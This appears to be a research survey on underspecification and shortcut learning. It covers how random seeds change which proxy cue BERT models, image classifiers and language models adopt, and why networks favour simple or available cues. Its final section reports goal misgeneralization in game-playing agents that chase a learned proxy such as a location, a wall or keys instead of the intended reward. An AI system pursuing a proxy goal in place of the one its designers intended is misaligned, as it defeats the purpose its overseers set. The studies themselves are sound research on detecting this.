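The language experiments used BERT, a model that learns from a large body of text by predicting hidden words. Five pretraining runs with different seeds, each followed by 20 fine-tuning runs per task, gave 100 models for each task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. The stress test compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking", and did the same for other occupations. If a model relies on gender as a proxy, the difference between the two ratings should follow the share of women in each occupation.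 The correlation with US employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. For pronoun resolution, where a model must decide who "he" or "she" refers to, the correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the seed made about as much difference as changing the type of model.

Because each of the five pretrained models was fine-tuned several times, the variation can also be divided between pretraining and fine-tuning. The reported ratio of variation between and within these five groups of runs suggests that the pretraining seed accounts for about 30% of the variance in gender correlation on the similarity task and 26% on the pronoun task, with the rest arising in fine-tuning. These estimates are rough because there were only five pretraining runs. On StereoSet, a separate test of stereotyped word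 choices, the five pretrained models spanned 3.35 points, more than the range among the top six models on the public leaderboard, which differed in size, architecture and training data.

The last case study concerns the kidney injury model, which uses hospital records to predict whether a patient will develop an injury within 48 hours. Hospitals order routine blood tests in the morning and extra tests at other hours for patients who need closer monitoring, so the timing of a test may be a proxy for risk. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models, using five seeds for each of three types of network unit. Their held-out scores ranged from 34.6 to 36.6 on a scale that combines precision and recall. The researchers then shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. Scores fell and varied more between models. Some of this variation may come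 from the type of unit, but two models that differed only in their seed also responded very differently. The changes reversed many of both models' decisions about whether a patient was at risk, but the reversals were mostly for different patients or at different times in each model.

The procedure also works with arbitrary choices other than the seed. Geneticists who predict a trait from DNA often pick one variant to represent a cluster of closely correlated ones. D'Amour and colleagues trained 1,000 linear models to predict eye pressure from different sets of representatives, using data from mostly British people. The models did about equally well on other British people, but their accuracy varied much more on non-British people, and the rank correlation between accuracy on the two groups was only 0.135. Varying only the seed would reveal little in a linear model like this, because the variants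 are chosen before training.

### One hundred copies of BERT

The largest spread in these studies comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a standard dataset for this task. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

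They suspected that the models would learn proxies based on the form of the sentences. One such proxy, lexical overlap, is to answer "implied" whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. This often works on MNLI, but it fails when the first sentence is "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the second is "The lawyer visited the doctor". The HANS test set contains many pairs like this. A model that always follows the proxy gets none of them right, whereas one that guesses gets half.

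All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI examples. On the pairs that swap subject and object, their scores ranged from 0% to 66%. On another group of pairs, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager", they ranged from 4% to 76%. Over all the lexical-overlap pairs on which the proxy fails, the average was 28% and the range was 5% to 55%, so even the best model did little better than guessing. The seed strongly affected how much a model relied on the proxy, but the models tended to rely on it across seeds.

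*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work by Juneja and colleagues on the same 100 models. They grouped the models by whether one could move between their weights without crossing a region of high error. The two resulting groups were almost the same as those found by sorting the models by performance on the lexical-overlap pairs. The models that rely on word overlap and those that make more use of syntax therefore seem to occupy separate low-error regions, and small chance events early in fine-tuning could determine which region a run ends up in.

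McCoy and colleagues offer underspecification as an explanation: training is about equally likely to reach many different solutions, so the choice among them is "essentially arbitrary". They propose stronger inductive biases or more varied training data as remedies. An earlier experiment they describe qualifies this explanation. Researchers trained 100 copies of each of six types of network on artificial data that fit two rules. Some types learned the same rule in nearly every run, while in others some copies mostly followed one rule and the rest mostly followed the other. The data were equally ambiguous for all six types, so the architecture influenced how much the seed mattered. In another experiment they cite, most of 5,000 recurrent networks failed to combine familiar operations in new ways but a small number succeeded, so a researcher who trained only ten might well have concluded that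 such networks never succeed.

The training data can also affect how much the learned rule varies across seeds. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) attributes unstable learning of hierarchical rules to the data and examines when it occurs. A hierarchical rule depends on how the words of a sentence group into phrases, so it can differ from a rule based on word order even when both fit every training sentence.

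An average can hide a split between runs. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) repeatedly trained models of many sizes to add numbers, using different seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes, the runs fell into a high-scoring and a low-scoring cluster, with few in between. If 70% of runs at one size score 10% and the other 30% score 90%, the average is 34%, a score that no run gets. Someone who trains only one model at each size might see ability jump suddenly or improve smoothly, depending on which cluster each run lands in. The researchers found both patterns by choosing different seeds.

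### Whether the variation matters

Scores differ between runs even on ordinary test data, and researchers have long treated this as a nuisance. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, argues that the differences are mostly harmless. He trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart. To find out whether some seeds produced better models, he split the 10,000 test images into halves. The quarter of models that did best on the first half were only 0.02% better than average on the second, and the best model on the first half wasn't above average on the second.

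Jordan explains this by treating errors as independent events. Each test image has its own error rate εᵢ, the share of runs that misclassify it. If an error on one image tells us nothing about errors on others, a model's score is like the average of n separate tosses of biased coins, and its variance is

(1/n²) × the sum of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) over the n images.

For training runs of 64 epochs (passes through the data), this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. Only the excess reflects real differences in quality between the models. Subtracting the squares gives 0.149² − 0.145² ≈ 0.0012, whose square root is about 0.034 points. Jordan's estimate, from unrounded figures, is 0.033. With unlimited test images, nearly all the models would have almost the same score.

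He also gives a reason to expect this much random variation. Repeated training tends to be calibrated, meaning that of the images that 30 to 40% of runs label "cat", about 30 to 40% really are cats. For tasks with two classes, he proves that calibration makes the expected variance in test-set accuracy between runs roughly the error rate divided by twice the number of test examples, provided that real differences between models are small. An error rate of 10% on 10,000 images would produce a standard deviation of about 0.22 points. Across 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, this formula predicted the variation almost perfectly (R² = 0.996).

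Jordan notes that the argument doesn't extend to data outside the training distribution. He trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, and used the same correction to estimate the real differences between them.

| Test data | Standard deviation of true accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| ImageNet, held-out | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, a new sample meant to match ImageNet | 0.071 |
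| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, a shifted set with many sketch-like images | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

The variance on sketches is about 57 times the variance on held-out photographs. Jordan describes training as stable when judged on the main distribution and unstable when judged on shifted ones. D'Amour and colleagues similarly found that accuracy varied too much on ObjectNet for luck to explain, but not on ordinary ImageNet data. The two sides therefore disagree much less than their conclusions suggest. Developers have reason to worry about the seed if they need a classifier to work on data unlike the training data, but little reason otherwise.

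Still, 0.257 points is tiny compared with the range of 0% to 66% among the BERT models. Jordan proves that the variance of a model's true error rate equals the average covariance between its errors on pairs of test examples, which helps to explain the gap. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, and half of all runs get any given item wrong. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the score is 1.6 points. If one learned rule decides all 1,000 answers, half the models score 0%, the rest score 100%, and the standard deviation is 50 points. A broad collection of sketches involves many features, so many of the differences between models average out. The subject-object pairs all depend on whether the model uses word order, so its errors on them rise and fall together. A small spread on a broad shifted test set is therefore weak evidence that the models rely on the same features.

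On the shifted test sets in Jordan's experiment, models that did well on sketches did somewhat better than average on ImageNet-R (R² = 0.14), but sketch accuracy was almost unrelated to accuracy on ObjectNet (R² = 0.001). No seed produced a generally robust model. D'Amour and colleagues likewise found little correlation between most of their language stress tests, except for some pairs that test the same thing.

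They also analyze a simplified network in which the first layer keeps its random weights and only the second layer learns. As the numbers of units, inputs and examples grow together, any two random first layers give the same held-out error. Yet for each first layer, there is a small shift, the same for every input, that roughly triples that network's error and hardly affects networks with other first layers. The shift is chosen to do harm, so the result is little evidence of how often damaging shifts occur in practice, but it shows that networks with equal held-out error can have different weaknesses.

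Jordan found another exception when he fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a small dataset of about 3,700 sentence pairs. Even on data of the same kind as the training data, the larger BERT's true accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller one. D'Amour and colleagues used the larger version, so some of the variation in their language results could come from runs that trained badly. That seems unlikely for natural language inference, since all 100 of their models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on one standard test set. McCoy and colleagues used the smaller version and still found a huge spread on HANS.

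Researchers can't remove the variation between runs by fixing one source of randomness. In long CIFAR-10 trainings, Jordan got almost the same spread when he changed only the initial weights as when he also changed the order of the images and the random alterations made to them. Multiplying a single starting weight by 1.001 made two runs disagree on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for entirely different seeds. When a proxy depends on the seed, there may be no property of the seed that explains the outcome, and a developer would have to train the model to find out whether it adopts the proxy.

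### Language models pretrained from scratch

Fine-tuning studies usually start every run from one pretrained model, which could be unusual. To study variation in pretraining, researchers have released sets of models that differ only in their seeds. The MultiBERTs, by Sellam and colleagues, are 25 such versions of the smaller BERT. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) did the same for models that generate text by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. It added 45 runs to five existing ones, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The seed determined the initial weights and the composition of the training batches.

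Average accuracy on multiple-choice questions was similar across seeds for models of the same size, and the models went through the same stages of learning at about the same time. Only two runs, both of 410-million-parameter models, differed from the others by more than two standard deviations on a task. They were also the only runs in which the training error suddenly spiked. Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that pretraining is largely stable.

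The individual answers were less consistent. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two models agree as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

On two sets of science questions, κ between models trained with different seeds settled at about 0.5. If a question has four answers and the models choose each equally often, chance agreement is 25%, and a κ of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5% of questions. Two models with nearly the same accuracy would then give different answers more than a third of the time. They may still follow the same rules, because these are small models that get many questions wrong, and Jordan's results would lead us to expect scattered disagreement on hard items.

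Scores on gender bias tests also varied considerably between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks are unreliable and that the models' actual biases differ less than their scores. The same objection could apply to the gender results from BERT, but models fine-tuned from the same pretraining run tended to have similar scores, a pattern that measurement noise alone would not produce.

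Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that the PolyPythias models assign to the next token. They used five seeds per size and measured the difference between two models as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all possible next tokens of

p × log(p/q),

where p and q are the two models' probabilities for a token. It is zero if the predictions are identical. If one model is split 80–20 between two tokens and another is split 50–50, it is about 0.28 bits.

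Training had four phases. For the first 16 steps, all the models gave nearly equal probability to every token. By step 256, they had become much more alike, because they had all learned how common each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they began to use the preceding text and diverged sharply. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Prediction error fell throughout, even while the models were diverging. The MultiBERTs similarly diverged and then slowly reconverged, although no early checkpoints exist to show the first two phases.

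Larger models agreed more closely, so models of the scale now in use might agree more than these small ones did. But Fehlauer and colleagues tested no model above 410 million parameters, and the largest multi-seed suite that van der Wal and colleagues mention consists of ten 7-billion-parameter models whose intermediate checkpoints aren't public. Closer average agreement also might not extend to the choice of proxy. The models agreed best on frequent words and on function words such as "the", but on rare words they ended training further apart than they began.

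A proxy and the intended rule rarely give different answers on ordinary text. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on the difference, and two models are 5 bits apart on that token. That adds only 0.0005 bits to their average divergence. The sample in this study had 4,662 tokens, so on average it would contain fewer than one such case. The researchers also found the four phases on BLiMP, a more targeted test made of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Unlike HANS, though, BLiMP doesn't set a proxy that worked in training against the intended rule. Pairs of the 100 BERT models agreed on 93.1% of held-out examples, and no one could have predicted from that figure how differently the models would handle a swapped subject and object.

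### When every run fails in the same way

Comparing runs can reveal only solutions that differ between them. If every run adopts the same proxy, the spread is zero, as it would be if every run had learned the intended rule. For example, "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply that the senators helped the managers, but all 100 of McCoy and colleagues' models scored between 0% and 4% on passive sentences like this in HANS. HANS has 15 types of sentence pair on which a proxy gives the wrong answer, and on five of them no model scored above 5%. These failures are worse than those on the subject-object swap, where the average was 19%, but a researcher who looked only for disagreement between models would have missed them.

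The failure is visible here because HANS has correct labels and includes passive sentences. Without such a test, retraining would not show where to look. The errors that all the models share on ordinary data are only a partial guide. All 100 models mislabeled the same 526 of 9,815 held-out MNLI examples. Some of these errors fit the word-overlap proxy, but others involve counting, knowledge of the world or labels that are arguably wrong.

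The fact that a model fails with every seed also doesn't show why it fails. The scores on passive sentences are consistent with both structural failure and a strong simplicity bias. To distinguish between them, one could train the model not to use word overlap and see whether its accuracy on MNLI falls.

The runs might also agree because all 100 models began with the same pretrained BERT. A bias that arose by chance in that one pretraining run would look like a bias of the whole method. When D'Amour and colleagues repeated pretraining, the pretraining seed accounted for roughly 16% of the variance in overall HANS accuracy, by the same rough estimate as before. This makes the concern realistic, though it doesn't show how much results on passive sentences in particular would vary.

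Even if 100 runs all have the same outcome, a rare alternative is still possible. If 1% of runs learned to handle passives, a sample of 100 would miss them all 37% of the time. More runs would make such a miss less likely, but they wouldn't show which feature the models share. To find that out, a researcher has to know the candidate features and test the models on inputs for which those features give different answers.

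## Experiments with several cues that predict the label equally well

A researcher who builds the training data can know the candidate features in advance. The researcher usually plants two or more cues in every example, each sufficient to predict the label, and then tests the trained network on examples where the cues predict different labels. If most training runs produce a network that relies on the same cue, even though all the cues work equally well in training, an inductive bias must be the cause.

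To find out which cue a network relies on, Shah and colleagues scramble one cue by replacing its value in each test example with the value from another example chosen at random. The scrambled cue then carries no information about the label, while the others still do. If the two classes are equally common, a network that relied only on the scrambled cue drops to 50% accuracy, while the accuracy of a network that did not use it stays the same.

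However, accuracy can exaggerate a network's preference for one cue over another. Suppose a network adds two cues, each worth +1 or −1, with weights of 0.51 and 0.49, and answers according to the sign of the total. When the cues disagree, the answer always follows the first. Scrambling the first cue therefore gives 50% accuracy and scrambling the second gives 100%, as if the network ignored the second cue. But the total depends on both cues, since it is ±1 when they agree and ±0.02 when they disagree. Shah and colleagues therefore also compared the networks' output scores before and after scrambling.

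### One simple cue among 249 complex ones

In the main artificial dataset, one feature predicts the label with a single straight boundary, while each of the others has five bands. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied only on the first feature. Scrambling all the banded features at once left even the networks' output scores essentially unchanged.

The most lopsided test had 249 complex features and one simple one. A network with a hidden layer of 2,000 units used only the simple feature. Lack of capacity can't explain this, because networks learned the complex features when the simple one was missing. A random choice among the 250 features would pick the simple one 0.4% of the time. In the volume theory, where each bit of simplicity can double a function's probability, the simple feature would need an advantage of about eight bits to be as likely as the other 249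 combined.

Shah and colleagues also prove a theorem for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. In the data, the first input x₁ equals the label y, which is +1 or −1. The second input x₂ is 0 when y is −1, and is +1 or −1 at random when y is +1. The other d − 2 inputs are noise. Either x₁ or x₂ is enough to predict the label, but x₂ needs two thresholds rather than one. After a fixed number of training steps, the network almost certainly has a low test error, and its weights on x₁ exceed those on x₂ by a factor that grows roughly as √d. The weights on x₂ stay close to their random starting values.

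The first training steps from small random weights respond mainly to the average of the label y times each input. The product y × x₁ is always 1, but y × x₂ averages zero because its positive and negative values cancel. These steps therefore strengthen the weights on x₁ and barely change those on x₂. The theorem does not cover much longer training.

A classifier that used all the features would separate the classes by a wider distance and be harder to fool. When Shah and colleagues looked for a single small change to the inputs that would ruin a network's predictions, over 99% of the change fell on the simple cue. (Morwani and colleagues derive a similar preference from margin maximization, but their margin is relative to the size of the weights and isn't a distance between inputs.)

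The image experiment used pictures of a handwritten digit above a photograph. Pictures in one class had a 0 above a car, and those in the other had a 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks classified the pictures perfectly. Scrambling the photographs did not change their accuracy, but scrambling the digits reduced it to about chance. Two other pairings of digits and photographs gave the same result. The two cues were slightly less evenly matched than in the artificial test, because a network trained on the photographs alone reached only 95.4% accuracy. The researchers also treated the digit as the simple cue by analogy, without counting boundary pieces for the images.

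### Ensembles and shared errors

An ensemble combines the predictions of several separately trained networks. This helps if the networks make different mistakes. If five networks are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. With ten such networks, and ties broken at random, the ensemble is right about 95% of the time.

Shah and colleagues built ensembles for two datasets on which single networks scored about 75%. The first was the dataset with equally simple features, where the seed determines which feature a network uses. Ensembles of five and ten networks improved accuracy by about 15% and 20%. If these are percentage points, the gains match what independent errors would produce. The second dataset combined noiseless seven-band features with a one-piece feature that was uninformative in half the examples. Ensembles of three,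 five and ten networks all stayed at 75%, because every network relied on the noisy one-piece feature and misclassified the same examples.

If the seed had determined the cue in the second dataset, some of the ten networks would have used a banded feature and voting would have recovered part of the lost accuracy. The first dataset shows that this method can detect such differences. The failure of the ensembles is therefore evidence that the networks tend to learn the same cue whatever the seed. An ensemble would help here only if something other than the seed made its members differ, such as a penalty for relying on the same features.

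### Color against scale, shape and orientation

Shah and colleagues decided in advance which cue was simple, whereas Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, gave networks several familiar visual cues and observed which one they relied on. Each image showed an object that varied in color, shape, scale and orientation, each with three categories. In training, the four cues always varied together, so that all the red objects, for example, might also be small squares at one angle. The test images included every combination, and the researchers scored the networks' answers against each cue. A network that uses only color scores 100% when color defines the right answer and 33.3% when any other cue does.

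They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network (ResNet20) and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, each with ten different initializations. All three types scored nearly 100% on color, with little variation between runs. The fully connected network and the transformer scored at chance on every other cue, while ResNet20 also scored above chance on scale, shape and orientation, in that order. Removing color from the cues made scale dominant.

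Scimeca and colleagues then tested whether networks would keep a cue they had already learned, even a disfavored one. For each cue, they trained ResNet20 on data in which only that cue determined the label, moved the resulting weights a random distance, and resumed training on the ambiguous images for 50 epochs. After a small move, the networks kept their original cue. As the distance increased, networks that had first learned shape, scale or orientation switched to color, while those that had first learned color returned to it even after large moves. Random starting weights therefore had little effect on which cue the networks used in this task, but training showed a form of path dependence, because trained starting weights could preserve a cue that the pipeline would otherwise almost never select.

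They also found curves through weight space that connected a color solution to an orientation solution while the training error stayed near zero. Along most of such a curve, the network relied on color, and it switched quickly to orientation only near the orientation end. All the networks on the curve fit the training data, so the pipeline is underspecified in the broad sense. The predominance of color solutions agrees with the volume theory, although one curve is a very small sample of a space with many thousands of dimensions.

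### Predictivity and availability

Two cues can be equally accurate and still differ in how easily a network can use them. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In their artificial data, each example has two hidden numbers, z₁ and z₂, whose signs tend to match the label. The network receives 100 numbers,

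x = a₁z₁w₁ + a₂z₂w₂,

where w₁ and w₂ are fixed random directions. Increasing the amplification a₁ makes the first cue larger in the input without making it more accurate. The researchers can also reduce a cue's availability by passing it through layers of a random network, which the trained network then has to undo.

When neither cue is perfect, a good classifier uses both, so some reliance on the more available cue is justified. Hermann and colleagues therefore calculate how much the best possible classifier would rely on that cue and subtract this amount from the trained network's reliance. They call the difference, which ranges from −1 to +1, shortcut bias.

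When both cues were right 90% of the time, networks favored the more available one. They were still biased toward it when it was right only 85% of the time but had 64 times the amplification. Deeper networks had a larger bias, while networks without nonlinear activation functions had little. The cues disagree often enough that a linear model can probably find the best weights regardless of the cues' scale. In the linear example with two weights, by contrast, a change of units altered how much the model relied on each feature because one feature was an exact multiple of the other, so the data couldn't determine the weights.

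Hermann and colleagues also analyze very wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer. After several approximations, they find that the network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger a × μ, where a is the cue's amplification and μ is the distance from zero to the cue's average in each class. A cue that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. By this formula, the network becomes more sensitive to the less accurate cue once that cue's amplification is about 1.24 times as great as the other's. The formula predicts which sensitivity is larger, but not by how much. The two sensitivities first differ in a ninth derivative, so the difference could be tiny near the threshold.

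Enlarging a cue in an image has a similar effect to amplifying it. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the color of each shape indicated the label. A standard image network relied more on whichever shape covered more pixels. When the circle was four times as available, the network relied more on it even if its color predicted the label less accurately than the square's. This might explain why classifiers often rely on backgrounds, which tend to cover more of a photograph than the object does.

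### How an early lead can grow

*Gradient starvation* is one reason why a network that learns the easy cue first may not learn the others later. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which used it to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) developed the idea into a general account of why networks neglect useful features.

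Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss. For a label y of +1 or −1 and an output score s, this loss is log(1 + e^(−ys)). How strongly an example pushes on the weights depends on

1 / (1 + e^(ys)).

At the start, s is near 0 and this factor is 0.5. Once the easy cue has raised ys to 5, the factor is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. This factor multiplies every weight update, so the second cue now changes the network about 75 times more slowly, although it is as informative as before.

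Pezeshki and colleagues define starvation formally by breaking down what a very wide network can learn into features of different strengths. Feature i starves feature j if making i stronger reduces the trained network's response to j. They prove that this happens for two features of unequal strength when the training examples mix them. In a small demonstration, they shifted two curved groups of points slightly so that a straight line could just separate them. The network then no longer learned the curve and used only the horizontal position. It still didn't learn the curve with longer training, a different optimizer or several standard ways of preventing overfitting.

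Gradient starvation can widen one cue's lead over the others, whatever caused that lead. If one cue is much easier to learn, it will lead in every run, and all the runs will favor it. If the cues are about equally easy, small differences in the starting weights could determine which one leads, and different runs will favor different cues. This mechanism would explain both of Shah and colleagues' ensemble results. It would also mean that runs can differ widely even if training doesn't stay neutral between the cues, since a tiny random advantage at the start could grow into complete reliance on one cue.

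### Attempts to change the preference

Fully connected networks relied only on the one-piece feature even when Shah and colleagues changed the optimizer or activation function, penalized large weights, switched off random units during training, or multiplied the starting weights by factors from 0.1 to 10. For the data in which that feature was noisy, they also tried 180 combinations of optimizer settings and kept the one with the best validation accuracy, but the preference for it remained.

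They also tried adversarial training, in which the network has to classify inputs that an algorithm has altered to fool it. The data had ten five-band features with narrow gaps between the bands and ten seven-band features with wider gaps. When the alterations were small, the networks learned to combine several of the five-band features. Resisting larger alterations would have also required the seven-band features, but the networks didn't learn to use them and fell to 50% accuracy.

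Pezeshki and colleagues had more success with spectral decoupling, a method aimed at gradient starvation that penalizes large output scores instead of large weights. This keeps the easy cue from pushing the scores so high that the network stops learning from the other cues. They tested the method on telling blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. Accuracy on the group the network classified worst rose from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

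They also trained networks on colored digits whose color matched the label in most training images but contradicted it in most test images. Spectral decoupling raised test accuracy from 24% to 68%, although the network still learned the color cue. When shown colored images without digits, it followed the color as often as an ordinary network did, but with less confidence, so the digit's shape could determine the prediction when both were present. The result shows that a different penalty can change which cue determines the prediction. However, the researchers tuned the penalty on the test images, and a developer who didn't know about the proxy would not have had a set of images where color usually contradicted the label.

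In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues changed the activation function, building on Teney's earlier finding that ReLU units are critical to the simplicity bias of typical networks. They represented the activation function as a curve with about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trains a new network from random weights with the current curve, and an outer loop adjusts the curve to improve the network's accuracy on a validation set.

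They applied the method to collages of digits and photographs with ten classes. An ordinary ReLU network used only the digits and performed at chance when only the photographs were informative. When the researchers optimized the curve for validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label, new networks with that curve relied much more on the photographs. The four activation functions that Shah and colleagues tried had no such effect, perhaps because standard functions resemble one another more than they resemble these irregular curves.

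Teney and colleagues conclude that the bias reflects the fit between architecture and data and isn't an inevitable effect of SGD. The experiment supports this, with two reservations. First, the validation images in effect determined which cue the outer loop favored, although the networks' own training data remained ambiguous. Second, even with the changed activation function, the networks went back to relying mainly on the digits after enough training, so a developer who used this method would also need to know when to stop.

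### Whether "simple" explains the choice

Saying that a network relies on a cue because it is simpler is circular unless researchers can measure simplicity without looking at which cue the network uses. The experiments differ in how well they do this.

| Experiment | What makes a cue simple or available | How the researchers established it |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, artificial features | Few straight pieces in the boundary | Built into the data before training |
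| Shah and colleagues, digits and photographs | Resemblance to the artificial features | Assumed before training, without a measurement |
| Scimeca and colleagues | A small network can memorize the cue | Measured in separate training runs, presented after the ranking |
| Hermann and colleagues, artificial cues | High amplification or large area | Built into the data before training |
| Hermann and colleagues, natural photographs | More reliance than accuracy justifies | Inferred from the trained networks, then tested |

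Scimeca and colleagues estimated each cue's complexity by finding the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn its labels with under 1% training error. Color took about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 weren't enough for orientation. ResNet20 preferred the cues in exactly this order. Four cues can be ordered in 24 ways, so the match could be luck, and the researchers didn't present the measurement as a prediction. The complexity estimates also don't fit another of their results. A network could move farther from a solution based on shape than from one based on scale and still keep its cue, although shape was more complex.

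The last row of the table comes closest to circular reasoning. Hermann and colleagues trained networks to classify birds, found that the networks relied on the background more than its accuracy justified, and concluded that the background was more available. By itself, this conclusion only restates the preference without explaining it. But when they made the background smaller or removed its color, the networks became better at classifying birds on misleading backgrounds. This is evidence about what makes a cue available, and it could help predict the result in a new set of photographs.

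Researchers can also measure natural-looking cues before training. Hermann and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Hermann and Lampinen with pairs of equally predictive image features. Trained networks usually favored the feature that a linear classifier could more easily read from the untrained network's internal activity. Marty and colleagues went further by separately measuring how hard each feature was to learn and using those measurements to predict when a network would switch cues.

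The measures don't all describe the same property. In Hermann and colleagues' amplification experiments, both cues need only one threshold, so they are equally simple by Shah and colleagues' count of pieces, yet networks favor the cue with the larger numbers. A large circle also takes no longer to describe than a small one. But Shah and colleagues' theorem still holds when the simple cue separates the classes by a much narrower gap than the banded cue does. Predicting which cue a network will use therefore requires considering both the size of the cue and the shape of the boundary.

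These properties may have learning speed in common. High amplification produces larger updates, while a banded cue produces almost none at first because its average correlation with the label is zero. Gradient starvation would then turn the faster cue's lead into a lasting preference. But speed doesn't seem to explain everything. Teney and colleagues' networks went back to the digits after first relying more on the photographs, and Scimeca and colleagues' networks could drift to color after starting near a shape solution. Neither should happen if the first cue a network learns always starves the rest. The second case is weaker evidence, because moving the weights may have damaged the network's ability to use shape.

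Researchers also use the word "availability" differently. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses a measure of availability that rises both with how early the network learns a cue and with how strongly the cue correlates with the label. Hermann and colleagues introduced the term to separate how easily a network can use a cue from how accurately the cue predicts the label, and they criticize the "strength" in Pezeshki and colleagues' theory for mixing the two. If a measure mixes them, a finding that networks prefer available cues might only mean that they prefer accurate ones.

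### Cues that are closer together

The strongest results come from cues that differ enormously in complexity. Scimeca and colleagues estimate that orientation needs more than 200 times as many parameters as color. In a realistic task, a proxy and the intended goal may be much closer in complexity, and a preference for simplicity would then have less effect on which one the model learns.

Scimeca and colleagues repeated their experiment with photographs of faces in which age, gender and ethnicity predicted the label equally well. All three types of network relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no cue dominated. The fully connected network's scores varied more between runs than the others', but the ranking stayed the same. None of the three cues could account for the networks' perfect accuracy on images like those in training, so the networks were probably also using a cue that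 nobody had labeled. Researchers who plant cues in natural images can't be sure that there are no others.

Even in controlled experiments, networks often rely only partly on any one cue. ResNet20 made some use of scale and shape alongside color, the bias in Hermann and colleagues' networks changed gradually, and a network trained with spectral decoupling learned both color and shape. The complete reliance that Shah and colleagues found is therefore one end of a range. When a network uses several cues, predicting its behavior requires knowing how much weight it gives each one, and these weights could vary with the seed even if the order of preference stays the same.

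The hundred BERT models may be an example. They tended to rely on word overlap, which looks simpler than syntax, but how much they relied on it varied greatly between runs. We might expect this if the two rules are close in complexity and the starting conditions determine how far each one develops. Testing this would require measuring how complex each rule is for BERT, independently of which rule the models end up using.

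## Reinforcement learning agents retrained on an ambiguous goal

Agents that play simple games are easier to study than the BERT models. The game's designer knows exactly which features coincide with the reward, and researchers can count how often an agent goes to each object without having to interpret its behavior. In a small enough maze, a training run takes less than an hour, so they can repeat it hundreds of times.

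### Coins, corners and keys

In their coin game, Langosco and colleagues also measured how often an agent would run into an invisible coin by accident. Agents trained only with the coin at the right-hand end mostly ran past a visible coin, but they missed it less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so they were not completely indifferent to it.

In another game, the agent had to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner, and gradually made that region larger. The agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which surprised the researchers. In the coin game, by contrast, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels had greatly reduced the problem. The results may differ because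 a randomly placed coin can be far from the end of the level, whereas an agent that heads for the corner still ends up close to cheese placed near it.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Rohin Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the coin experiment with ten seeds and found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough to teach agents to collect it wherever it appeared. (This is a different Shah from the one who studied simple and banded features.)

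Agents may also adopt proxies for reasons other than simplicity. In a third game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The researchers suggest that agents learned to value keys because picking up a key happens more often than opening a chest and tends to lead to it.

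One training run can also produce two proxies. These agents have an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which predicts future reward and guides the actor's training. Both use the same image-processing layers. In the coin game, the critic predicted the most reward when the agent was next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the actor kept going right and passed through it all 114 times it got that far. The actor had learned to move right, not to reach the wall that the critic valued. The researchers attribute this mismatch to different inductive biases in the two parts, though the parts also learn from different signals.

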